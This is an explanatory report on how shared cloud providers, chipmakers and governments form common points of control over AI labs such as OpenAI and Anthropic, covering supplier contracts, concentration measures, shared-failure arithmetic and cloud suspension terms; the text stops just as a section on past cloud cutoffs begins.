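# Shared cloud and chip supply as a common point of control over AI labs

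## AI labs, the compute they run on and the companies that supply it

An AI lab is an organisation that builds large AI models. Three of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google's own lab, Google DeepMind. All of them need compute, the processing capacity for training and running models. Compute comes from AI chips, processors designed for this work, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from a small number of cloud companies. Those companies depend on a small number of chip designers, and the same Taiwanese manufacturer makes chips for all the leading American designers.

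This arrangement creates common points of control, which are single bodies whose decisions can stop, slow or expose several labs at once, even competing labs with different owners. Such a body might be a cloud company, a chip factory, or a government that can give orders to either. People who fear that a lab will build something dangerous may welcome such a body because it could stop or slow that lab. But it could also favour its friends, spy on their rivals or take control of the whole field. Its power to stop several labs at once also raises the question of how separate those labs are.

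### What labs do with compute

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In training, chips process a vast body of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to gradually improve the model's predictions. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. Better chips explain only part of this, since the computing power a dollar buys doubles only every two years or more. Most of the growth came from developers spending more money and connecting more chips.

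Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies at once. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much hardware each large developer uses. Research here includes experiments as well as final training runs, and experiments used most of the research compute in 2024.

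Training and inference both suffer when compute stops. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months, and the chips constantly need one another's results, so the run stops when the cluster does. Labs regularly save copies of the weights, so in a stoppage they lose time and the work done since the last copy, provided they can still reach that copy, which may be in the same supplier's data centre. Inference has no saved progress to resume from, and until the chips come back, users get no answers and the lab earns nothing.

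A lab also can't easily find a replacement that is large enough. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The later figure is as much power as 1.5 million American homes use. Epoch AI converts it to about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents", which count each chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. Its median estimate for Anthropic on the same date is about 1.2 million.

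### From the chipmaking machine to the lab

The chip supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips without it, though much less efficiently. In 2026 the trade-credit insurer Atradius still named ASML, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC as the firms on which AI hardware particularly depends.

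TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, buys those machines and makes chips to other companies' designs. It had a record 72.5% of this contract market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include older and simpler chips, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the market for the advanced processes that AI chips need.

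An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts their shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the estimates add up to 101%). TSMC also joins the memory and processor in one package. Packaging was the main bottleneck in the supply chain in late 2024, and memory replaced it in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027, with all three makers effectively sold out.

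Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all American companies, design most of the chips that AI labs run on. Epoch AI estimates that together they used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Nvidia is the largest; Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre GPU design above 90% in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, about three quarters of Google's compute consists of its own TPUs, which makes Google the main exception to dependence on Nvidia. A lab that moves from Nvidia chips to TPUs changes its chip designer, and perhaps its cloud provider, but it still depends on TSMC to make its chips and on the same three firms for memory.

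The finished chips go into data centres, which need land, cooling, permits and above all electricity. Large sites are scarce. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

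Many of those data centres belong to hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In the third quarter of 2026 these three had 26%, 19% and 16% of the cloud market, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). CoreWeave, a "GPU cloud" that mainly rents out AI chips, had 2%. These shares cover all cloud business, including payroll systems and film streaming, so ownership of AI chips is the better measure. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

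The labs are at the end of the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI presumes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions run mostly on their parent companies' chips. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's lab xAI in 2026, has its own data centres and rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google.

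Frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. The median estimates for the five largest add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, against a world total of more than 15 million. A lab in trouble with one supplier could in principle bid for some of the rest, though the same few companies own most of it. The share left over may also shrink, since Epoch AI thinks the top labs could take a much larger share within a few years.

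The firms at the top of the supply chain have few or no competitors, but they can only restrict AI labs' compute slowly. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor part of a chip about 16 weeks before the chip ships. If TSMC refused all new orders from a chip designer but finished the work already under way, deliveries would continue for some months, and every chip already in a data centre would keep running. A cloud company faces more competition than TSMC but can cut off a customer the same day.

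### Several teams under one sponsor

Research funders have long had several teams work on one problem. The best-known example is DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which calls the organisations it pays "performers". Each performer has its own staff and management. A programme manager at the agency designs the programme, selects the performers and follows their progress. In its slides, DARPA (2020) lists "No infrastructure" among its features: all the work happens outside the agency, and its technical staff serve fixed terms, typically about four years.

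Windham (2019), in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, gives two reasons for funding several teams within one programme. Sometimes a new system has several parts and each team builds one. Other times nobody knows which approach will work, so DARPA funds different ones to find out, and the teams meet occasionally to learn from each other.

That second reason also applies directly to AI labs, and the arrangement has two more benefits for them that Windham does not discuss. First, if one lab goes bankrupt, has its weights stolen or turns out to have a bad theory of how to make models safe, the others can carry on. Second, no single management directs all the work, though this benefit was only partial even at DARPA. The agency stops work that fails to produce results and moves the money elsewhere, so its performers have separate managers but all depend on one funder.

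Sharing a compute supplier could undo much of the benefit of funding several separate labs. DARPA can do without its own laboratories because the performers it funds bring theirs, but a lab that rents its compute depends on another company's equipment. If a funder pays four labs that all rent from the same cloud, each can still have its own board and its own ideas about safety, so the funder keeps the variety of ideas it wanted from having four. An outage would still stop all four at once, and the cloud company would have a power over the programme that the funder never gave it and may not have noticed.

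Rivals can share a supplier without being controlled by it, as factories on the same electricity grid do. But an electricity utility usually has a legal duty to serve its customers on equal terms, while a cloud company has much more freedom to choose its customers and terms. A supplier's control over a lab therefore depends on whether it can treat that lab worse than others, and on how quickly the lab could switch to another supplier. A lab can move to another cloud at some cost, but for advanced chips there is hardly any alternative to TSMC.

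### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

The idea of governing AI through its compute comes, in its present form, from Sastry and colleagues, who credit a 2018 discussion by T. Hwang. Several of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, which would be subject to such control. Others came from universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford.

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and the paper compares how governable each one is. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are public anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Skilled people are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to them. Compute is physical, and the paper argues that four of its properties together make it governable.

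A frontier cluster is detectable because it holds tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and fills a building the size of several football fields. A satellite picture of the building does not show what runs inside, so the owner has to monitor and report that.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else off it, most crudely by unplugging the network cable or the power. Two users also cannot have the same processing time, so time used by one lab is unavailable to others.

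Compute is quantifiable because one can count chips and look up their specifications, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Few firms make the chips that AI labs depend on. The properties of compute that matter most for the labs' independence are excludability and concentration. Whoever holds the chips can deny a lab access to them, which gives the holder power over the lab, and the concentration of supply determines how many labs that power reaches.

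Proponents of the argument acknowledge several gaps in it. As algorithms improve, a given level of ability takes less compute each year and becomes harder to detect or withhold. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) reply in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as more compute keeps producing better models. Their answer is weaker for small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and a rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

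A larger difficulty is that all four properties concern whether control is feasible, so they make it easier for a corrupt regulator as well as a careful one. Heim and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword" and warn that companies might capture the regulator, or officials might use the power for their own ends. They propose reserving advance controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and adding safeguards such as judicial review and public reports.

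### Cutting off, watching and ranking

Sastry and colleagues write that policymakers could use compute to enforce rules, see what developers are doing and steer resources between them. A supplier can do much the same with its own customers, whether or not it has any public purpose.

A compute supplier can withdraw compute that a lab is already using (a compute cutoff). For example, a cloud company can close a lab's account, which takes the lab's service offline. A supplier can also monitor how labs use its compute, since a data-centre operator can often tell training from inference by the network traffic alone, without reading the customer's data. Finally, a supplier can decide the order in which customers receive scarce chips or capacity (their allocation priority). In 2024 even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. Of these three powers, allocation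 priority is the one whose use against a lab is hardest for the lab to prove, because a long wait looks much the same whether the supplier disfavours the lab or has a real shortage.

A supplier may use these powers for its own reasons, such as an unpaid bill, a breach of contract or a wish to help its own lab. A government may instead make the supplier use them. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends a version of this. It would give cloud companies legal obligations to secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Under such a scheme the company pulls the plug, but the decision to pull it may have been the state's. (Where a government runs its own computing centre, as several now do for researchers, the two powers sit in one place.)

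A supplier has power only over its own customers, so a lab that rents from two clouds has some defence against either of them. It has much less defence against a government that can give both clouds the same order at the same time.

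## Which labs depend on which suppliers, and how to measure the overlap

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had contracts with at least six compute suppliers, and their lists of suppliers overlapped a lot. How well these contracts protect against any one supplier depends on that overlap and on how much of a lab's compute each supplier provides.

### Who supplies each lab

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies mainly on their power capacity and spending, and its ranges are wide. Contracts provide evidence about future supply. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a ledger kept by the market-news site AIStockWire, lists signed compute contracts at face value.

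OpenAI publishes no accounts, so the figures for its contracts come from its suppliers' filings and from announcements. The Chinese news report *Bernstein: OpenAI's compute infrastructure spending may reach $614 billion by 2030* (Yang, 2026) gives a breakdown by an analyst at the research firm Bernstein. Anthropic has a better source in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) draws on it for the minimum sums Anthropic owes the three big clouds, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) draws on it for the SpaceX figure.

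| Lab | Compute used at end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Chips it owns | Largest known outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Very few | Oracle, about $300bn; Microsoft, $250bn; Amazon, $138bn; CoreWeave, up to $22.4bn; Cerebras, about $20bn |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Most, through Google | SpaceX, which rents capacity to Google |
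| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Very few | Google, at least $121.3bn; SpaceX, up to $120.5bn; Amazon, at least $110.0bn; Microsoft, at least $44.9bn |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Most, through its parent | Google and CoreWeave, among contracts worth $65.2bn |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Most | None of comparable size |

OpenAI is still adding suppliers. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TensorWave, a GPU cloud that runs on AMD chips, will provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years. *AI: Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it plans to buy Google's TPUs, and that Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer them in the same week. If OpenAI buys the TPUs, it will depend partly on chips designed by Google, whose Gemini models compete with ChatGPT.

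Anthropic's suppliers changed quickly during 2026. Early in the year, Epoch AI named Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main suppliers and wrote that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic depended "almost entirely" on the five hyperscalers. Between May and October, Anthropic signed a series of deals with SpaceX. It also ordered about $80 billion of capacity from two GPU clouds, Lambda in America and Nscale in Britain, and committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which is better known for delivering web pages.

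Google DeepMind has access to a much larger fleet of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, but DeepMind shares it with Google's cloud customers, search engine and advertising business. Meta has no cloud customers, but its recommendation systems use a good part of its chips. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large independent lab that owned most of the compute it used, though outside investors own part of some of its data centres.

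Much less is public about Chinese labs, and the sizes of their contracts are mostly unknown. Epoch AI treats all the chips sold to companies in China as one group, which excludes smuggled chips and consists largely of Huawei's Ascend chips and of Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with American export rules. The arrangement between labs and suppliers broadly resembles the American one. Alibaba and Tencent each own both a large cloud and an AI lab, as Google does. DeepSeek, the best-known independent lab, grew out of a hedge fund that had bought its own Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, and those that do may depend on the same data centres as their American rivals.

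### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports of Anthropic's total compute commitments range from $475 billion, in Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), to $900.9 billion, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of the gap comes from counting different things. Before the S-1 filing, the usual figure was $517 billion, as in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

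| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517bn | The Information, September | Reporters' tally of known deals over eleven months, at their maximum value |
| At least $475bn | Kahn, October | Purchases of cloud compute only |
| $542–567bn | Forlini, October | $417bn of deals that start in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150bn of extra capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750bn | Kahn, October | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
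| $895.4bn | Sean, from the amendment of 2 November | All signed commitments for compute and infrastructure |
| $900.9bn | EconoTimes, from the amendment of 10 November | All purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute |
| $671.5bn | AIStockWire, November | Signed compute contracts, without data-centre leases |

Leases make the largest difference to the totals. The $900.9 billion includes an estimated $451.2 billion of future payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by 30 September. AIStockWire keeps data-centre leases in a separate table because a tenant often resells the space as cloud compute, and adding both would count the same money twice. The totals also grew between reports. Kahn's figure for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX was $389.9 billion, or about $269 billion without SpaceX's $120.5 billion. A week later, the amended filing gave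 $276.2 billion for the same three cloud companies.

These totals don't measure how much compute a supplier provides today. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the November total may never come due, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), because it covers arrangements that someone can still terminate or that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits.

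A supplier's share of a lab's spending can differ widely from its share of the lab's long-term commitments. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You noted in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Of that, $5.0 billion went to short-term compute. In the same quarter, SpaceX received $5.03 billion from a client it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported is Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, a supplier with about 13% of Anthropic's long-term commitments received about half of what Anthropic spent on compute that quarter. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing would be smaller, because Anthropic pays significantly more per unit for short-term compute than under its multi-year contracts.

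### Suppliers that are also investors, lenders and rivals

From January to June 2025, Anthropic's bills for compute and infrastructure were roughly double what it earned (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It needed outside money, and much of that came from the companies selling it compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in it. According to *Adding it Up: Four of Eighteen Ties Are Named on Both Sides* (Cape Fear Advisors 2026), which compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings, Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with it.

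Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent. Anthropic receives no cash from this arrangement. The debt carries 9% interest a year in normal conditions and 13% during a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Some of the other suppliers' money also comes with conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity, though Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts.

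These investments give the suppliers very few votes. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold a class of share that normally carries no vote, and ownership caps limit Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%. Under the structure in the S-1, the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the board. So Amazon can't fire Anthropic's chief executive, but it supplies a large share of Anthropic's compute and attaches conditions to some of its money. Shareholder votes don't measure either of these sources of influence.

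The same three clouds also compete with Anthropic and buy its models for their own products. Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and that they may "gain insight" into its operations. Microsoft is OpenAI's oldest and largest backer, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, and it now has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and rents compute to both. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic from the same fleet it uses to train its rival Grok models.

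A list of owners is misleading for a funder trying to keep several labs independent. OpenAI and Anthropic have different boards and founders and compete hard for customers, but Microsoft would notice a fall in demand at either one and has a financial reason to care how their competition turns out.

### Counting suppliers and counting the labs they reach

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. One divided by that sum gives an effective number of suppliers:

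effective number = 1 / Σs²

Here s is a supplier's share of the compute, as a fraction. Four suppliers with equal shares give a result of 4. If one supplier has 97% and three others have 1% each, the result is 1.06, which describes the situation better than a count of four suppliers does.

Take three invented labs of equal size, A, B and C, and three clouds, X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z | Effective number |
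|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 |
| Lab B | 40% | 60% | – | 1.9 |
| Lab C | 70% | – | 30% | 1.7 |
| All three together | 53% | 30% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Labs that lose at least half | A and C | B | none | |

If X refused to serve the labs, A would lose half its compute and C would lose 70%, even though the labs together have about 2.5 effective suppliers, which looks fairly diversified. A second measure, reach, is the number of labs that would lose at least half their compute if a given supplier refused to serve them. X has a reach of two, Y of one and Z of zero.

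The effective number can't do this job because it ignores which lab uses which supplier. Suppose that three labs each rent everything from a different cloud. The effective number for the group is 3, and each cloud can shut down one lab completely. Now suppose that each lab spreads its work evenly over all three clouds. The effective number is still 3, yet no cloud acting alone can take more than a third of anyone's compute. (Any two clouds acting together could then stop all three labs, so spreading the work has a price if the clouds are likely to act together.)

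The one-half threshold is arbitrary. X reaches all three labs if the threshold is 40%, but only C if it is anything over 50%. A lab that lost half its chips would probably suspend its training runs and keep serving its customers, so "stopped" here means that the lab stops competing to build better models for a while, though its website might well stay up. Pairs of suppliers are also worth checking. Together, X and Y could cut off 80% of A's compute, all of B's and 70% of C's, which matters if one government can give orders to both.

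Nobody outside the labs knows the actual supplier shares, but they can be roughly estimated from contracts. The $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts in AIStockWire's ledger gives an effective number of suppliers of about 3.1. Oracle is the largest, with 41% of the contract value, so no cloud provider has half.

Anthropic's result depends on whether one counts the full value of its contracts or the yearly payments. Its four large compute suppliers have an effective number of 3.6 by full value, and SpaceX's share is 30%. But the SpaceX deals run only to 2029, while Amazon's runs to 2036. If one instead counts yearly payments, using Sean's averages for the clouds and the $3.1 billion a month that Cape Fear Advisors calculate for SpaceX at full delivery, the effective number falls to 2.8 and SpaceX's share rises to 52%. SpaceX therefore has reach over Anthropic by yearly payments but not by full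 value.

Yearly payments are the better guide, because a lab that loses a supplier loses the compute it is buying from that supplier this year. They are still a crude measure, since the calculation mixes minimum payments with maximum ones and assumes a dollar buys as much compute at SpaceX as at Google. It also omits smaller suppliers and Anthropic's own planned data centres, which will reduce SpaceX's share as they open.

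### Suppliers behind the suppliers

The company a lab signs a contract with may not own the machines the lab uses. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from GPU clouds and rents them out again to its own customers. A lab that signs with both Microsoft and a GPU cloud could therefore be relying on the same data center under both contracts without knowing it. AIStockWire's ledger lists Microsoft as a buyer of $70.9 billion of compute, and in October Microsoft told investors that some of its rented capacity was arriving late.

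Suppliers further up the supply chain also have a wider reach. Apart from Google, the hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia's chips, and so does SpaceX. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would probably lose more than half of their new compute. DeepMind would be much less affected because it uses Google's TPUs.

As a cloud provider, Google has about 14% of Anthropic's total commitments. But roughly $400 billion of those commitments depend on TPUs, which Google designs and Anthropic gets partly through Broadcom. That is 45% of the November total, and half of the "roughly $800b" that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for the October filing. OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs will reduce its dependence on Nvidia and extend Google's reach to another lab.

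In the invented example, a single factory that makes all the chips for X, Y and Z has a reach of three, whichever clouds the labs use. TSMC is close to this in reality, since all five big American labs depend on it for new capacity. Chinese labs partly avoid relying on TSMC by using Huawei's chips, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of those, so these labs also share a manufacturer.

Location creates another kind of overlap, since every data centre is subject to the laws of the country it is in. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped where customers could rent Nvidia's AI chips in October 2023 from six large clouds, three American and three Chinese. They counted 187 cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres, in 39 countries. The chips were available in 101 of these regions, spread across 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101, the United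 States had 22, and the other 28 countries had 52 in total.

The newest chips were far more concentrated. Nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips good enough for training the "Compute North". The "Compute South" has older chips that are more useful for inference, and the "Compute Desert" has no public cloud AI compute. American export controls explain China's lack of H100s. For other countries, the study suggests other reasons, such as Nvidia's distribution network being strongest in the United States and American customers having wanted the chips first.

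The census counted regions without knowing how many chips each one held, and it left out TPUs and private clusters. Experts the researchers interviewed thought a full count of chips would make the American lead larger. The census is also three years old, and companies have built a great deal since. Still, even a lab that divided its training among Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2023 would most likely have had all of it within one government's jurisdiction.

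### The chance that every lab stops at once

A funder who pays for five labs can put up with one of them failing. What the funder most wants to avoid is all five stopping together, and reliability engineers have a simple formula for this kind of risk:

P(all n labs stop) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

A shared stop, such as a blockade of Taiwan or an order to every cloud provider, has a chance c of happening in a given period, say a year, and would stop all the labs. If it doesn't happen, which has a chance of 1 − c, each lab can still stop for its own reasons, with a chance of p. Those reasons are independent, so the chance that all n labs stop is then pⁿ.

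If five labs each have a 10% chance of being lost independently (p = 0.1), the chance of losing all of them is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. A shared cause with a 2% chance of taking out all five (c = 0.02) raises this about two thousand times, to 2.001%. Halving c would roughly halve the risk, while halving p would lower it by only about 0.001 percentage points.

Funding more labs barely reduces the chance of losing them all if they share a cause of failure. If each lab had an independent 10% chance of failing, going from three labs to ten would cut the chance of losing them all from one in a thousand to one in ten billion. Add a 2% chance of a shared cause that stops every lab, and the same change only cuts it from 2.1% to 2.0%. At that point, another supplier is probably worth more to a funder than another lab, as long as the new supplier doesn't buy its chips from the same factory.

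The formula assumes that a shared cause stops every lab, but many shared causes would stop only some of them. In the three-lab example, X can stop A and C but leaves B with 60% of its compute. If X has a 2% chance of refusing and p is again 0.1, the chance of losing all three labs is about 0.3%. If a factory that all three labs depend on has the same 2% chance of failing, the chance of losing all three is 2.1%. The number of labs a supplier can stop therefore matters about as much as how likely it is to fail.

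The weak point is c, because any value for it is a judgement. Nobody has a good record from which to estimate the yearly chance that TSMC stops shipping or that Washington orders every cloud to cut off its AI customers. A shared stop can also have a less dramatic cause than a war. On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had thought. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6% (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up: The Other Side of the Headline*).

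Existing data centres keep running when a supplier's share price falls, but many suppliers borrow to build new ones. CoreWeave serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so bad news about one of them could make it harder to finance capacity for the others. Anthropic warned investors that some of its compute could come late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers lose access to credit. Oracle was evidently under pressure over financing in November. It raised $20 billion, declared its OpenAI contract fully funded and dismissed in advance any report to the contrary, as Dina (2026) describes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

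By the same arithmetic, someone who wants a way to halt dangerous AI development would prefer a shared supplier. Suppose that stopping five labs requires five separate suppliers to cooperate, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five cooperate is then 59%, and one lab that keeps running may be enough to defeat the purpose. If a single supplier could stop all five labs, the chance would be 90%. People who want c to be small and people who want a way to halt development therefore want incompatible supply chains, and the formula can't be used to decide which group is right.

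### Switching time, contract terms and the will to act

All three measures treat the loss of a supplier as permanent. In practice a lab starts looking for replacements at once, and the harm depends on how long it takes to switch. Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia chips or AMD chips across several clouds. If Amazon stopped serving it, Anthropic could move its most urgent work to Google the same day, provided Google had spare chips. A lab with identical shares, and therefore the same effective number, might need months if all its software were written for one type of chip.

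Suppliers with equal shares can be easier or harder for a lab to leave, depending on their contract terms. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including those with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has to pay their minimums whether or not it uses the compute, so it can't cheaply reduce its dependence on a supplier it distrusts. It can leave if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, which gives those three companies some reason to keep delivering. Either side can end Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX at 90 days' notice after an initial period. The public documents don't disclose whether anyone can cancel $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts.

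Reach measures what a supplier could do, but most suppliers have good reasons not to do it. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's own revenue. The contracts equaled 63% of revenue for SpaceX, 39% for Broadcom and Akamai, and about 23 times revenue for Nscale, so these companies would hurt themselves badly by cutting Anthropic off. Alphabet would lose about 4% of its revenue, Microsoft 2% and Amazon 1.5%. They could afford that, although Amazon would also damage its investment in Anthropic, which is worth far more than the contract.

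The three suppliers that could most easily do without Anthropic's business also compete with it in selling AI models and services. A government that ordered any of them to act would lose none of the revenue that the supplier gets from Anthropic.

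## How a supplier can cut off a lab's compute

A cloud company can cut off a lab's compute remotely by disabling its account. It needs grounds under the contract and an employee with permission to disable the account, and it usually has to give notice. The lab then has to recover its stored models and find chips elsewhere, which takes much longer than the cutoff.

### Grounds, notice and suspension

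Standard cloud contracts let a supplier cut off a customer who breaks the terms, doesn't pay or becomes a security risk, when the law requires it, or when the contract runs out. Breach of terms is the broadest of these grounds for a lab, because the supplier can hold the lab responsible for what its users do. A lab with hundreds of millions of users can't keep all of them within the rules. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who violated its own usage policy. That policy differs from its suppliers' terms, but a supplier looking for a breach of its own terms could probably find one.

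Amazon and Google can suspend ordinary cloud customers under their published agreements. Under the 2024 version of the AWS Customer Agreement, Amazon may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice to you" if it decides that the customer or any of the customer's users has broken the agreement. Under the Google Cloud Terms of Service, Google first asks a customer to correct misuse, and may suspend one who doesn't do so "within 24 hours of Google's request".

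| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension at once | Security risk, possible liability or illegality, any breach, late payment | Protection of its systems or other customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirement |
| Suspension after a warning | No warning required | Misuse that continues 24 hours after a request to stop |
| Termination for a serious breach | After 30 days without a remedy, or at once if Amazon already has grounds to suspend | After 30 days without a remedy |
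| Termination without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Stored data afterwards | Available for 30 days if the customer has paid, but with no such promise after termination for cause | Access ends with the agreement |

Amazon may also terminate at once to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which is a looser condition than a court order.

Labs negotiate their own contracts, which may differ greatly from the published ones. A $110 billion contract presumably doesn't let Amazon terminate on 30 days' notice. But suspension is a separate power, and a promise not to terminate doesn't necessarily rule it out. Under the standard terms, a suspended customer still has a contract and still owes fees but can't use the machines.

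A supplier can suspend a lab in minutes by revoking the credentials that the lab's software uses to start machines, read storage and send traffic. On a cluster reserved for one customer, it can also close the network connection to the building, which takes minutes too.

The lab also loses access to its weights if the only copy is on the supplier's disks, though this is easy to prevent. A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills four terabytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second would copy it to another company's storage in under six minutes. Copying 8,000 terabytes of training data and logs over the same connection would take more than a week. Even a careful lab that keeps spare copies of all of this can't easily keep 200,000 spare chips.

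### Parler, Nayara Energy and an Israeli intelligence unit

No large cloud provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab, but other customers have lost their cloud services. Their cases give some idea of how fast a cutoff happens and how hard it is to escape.

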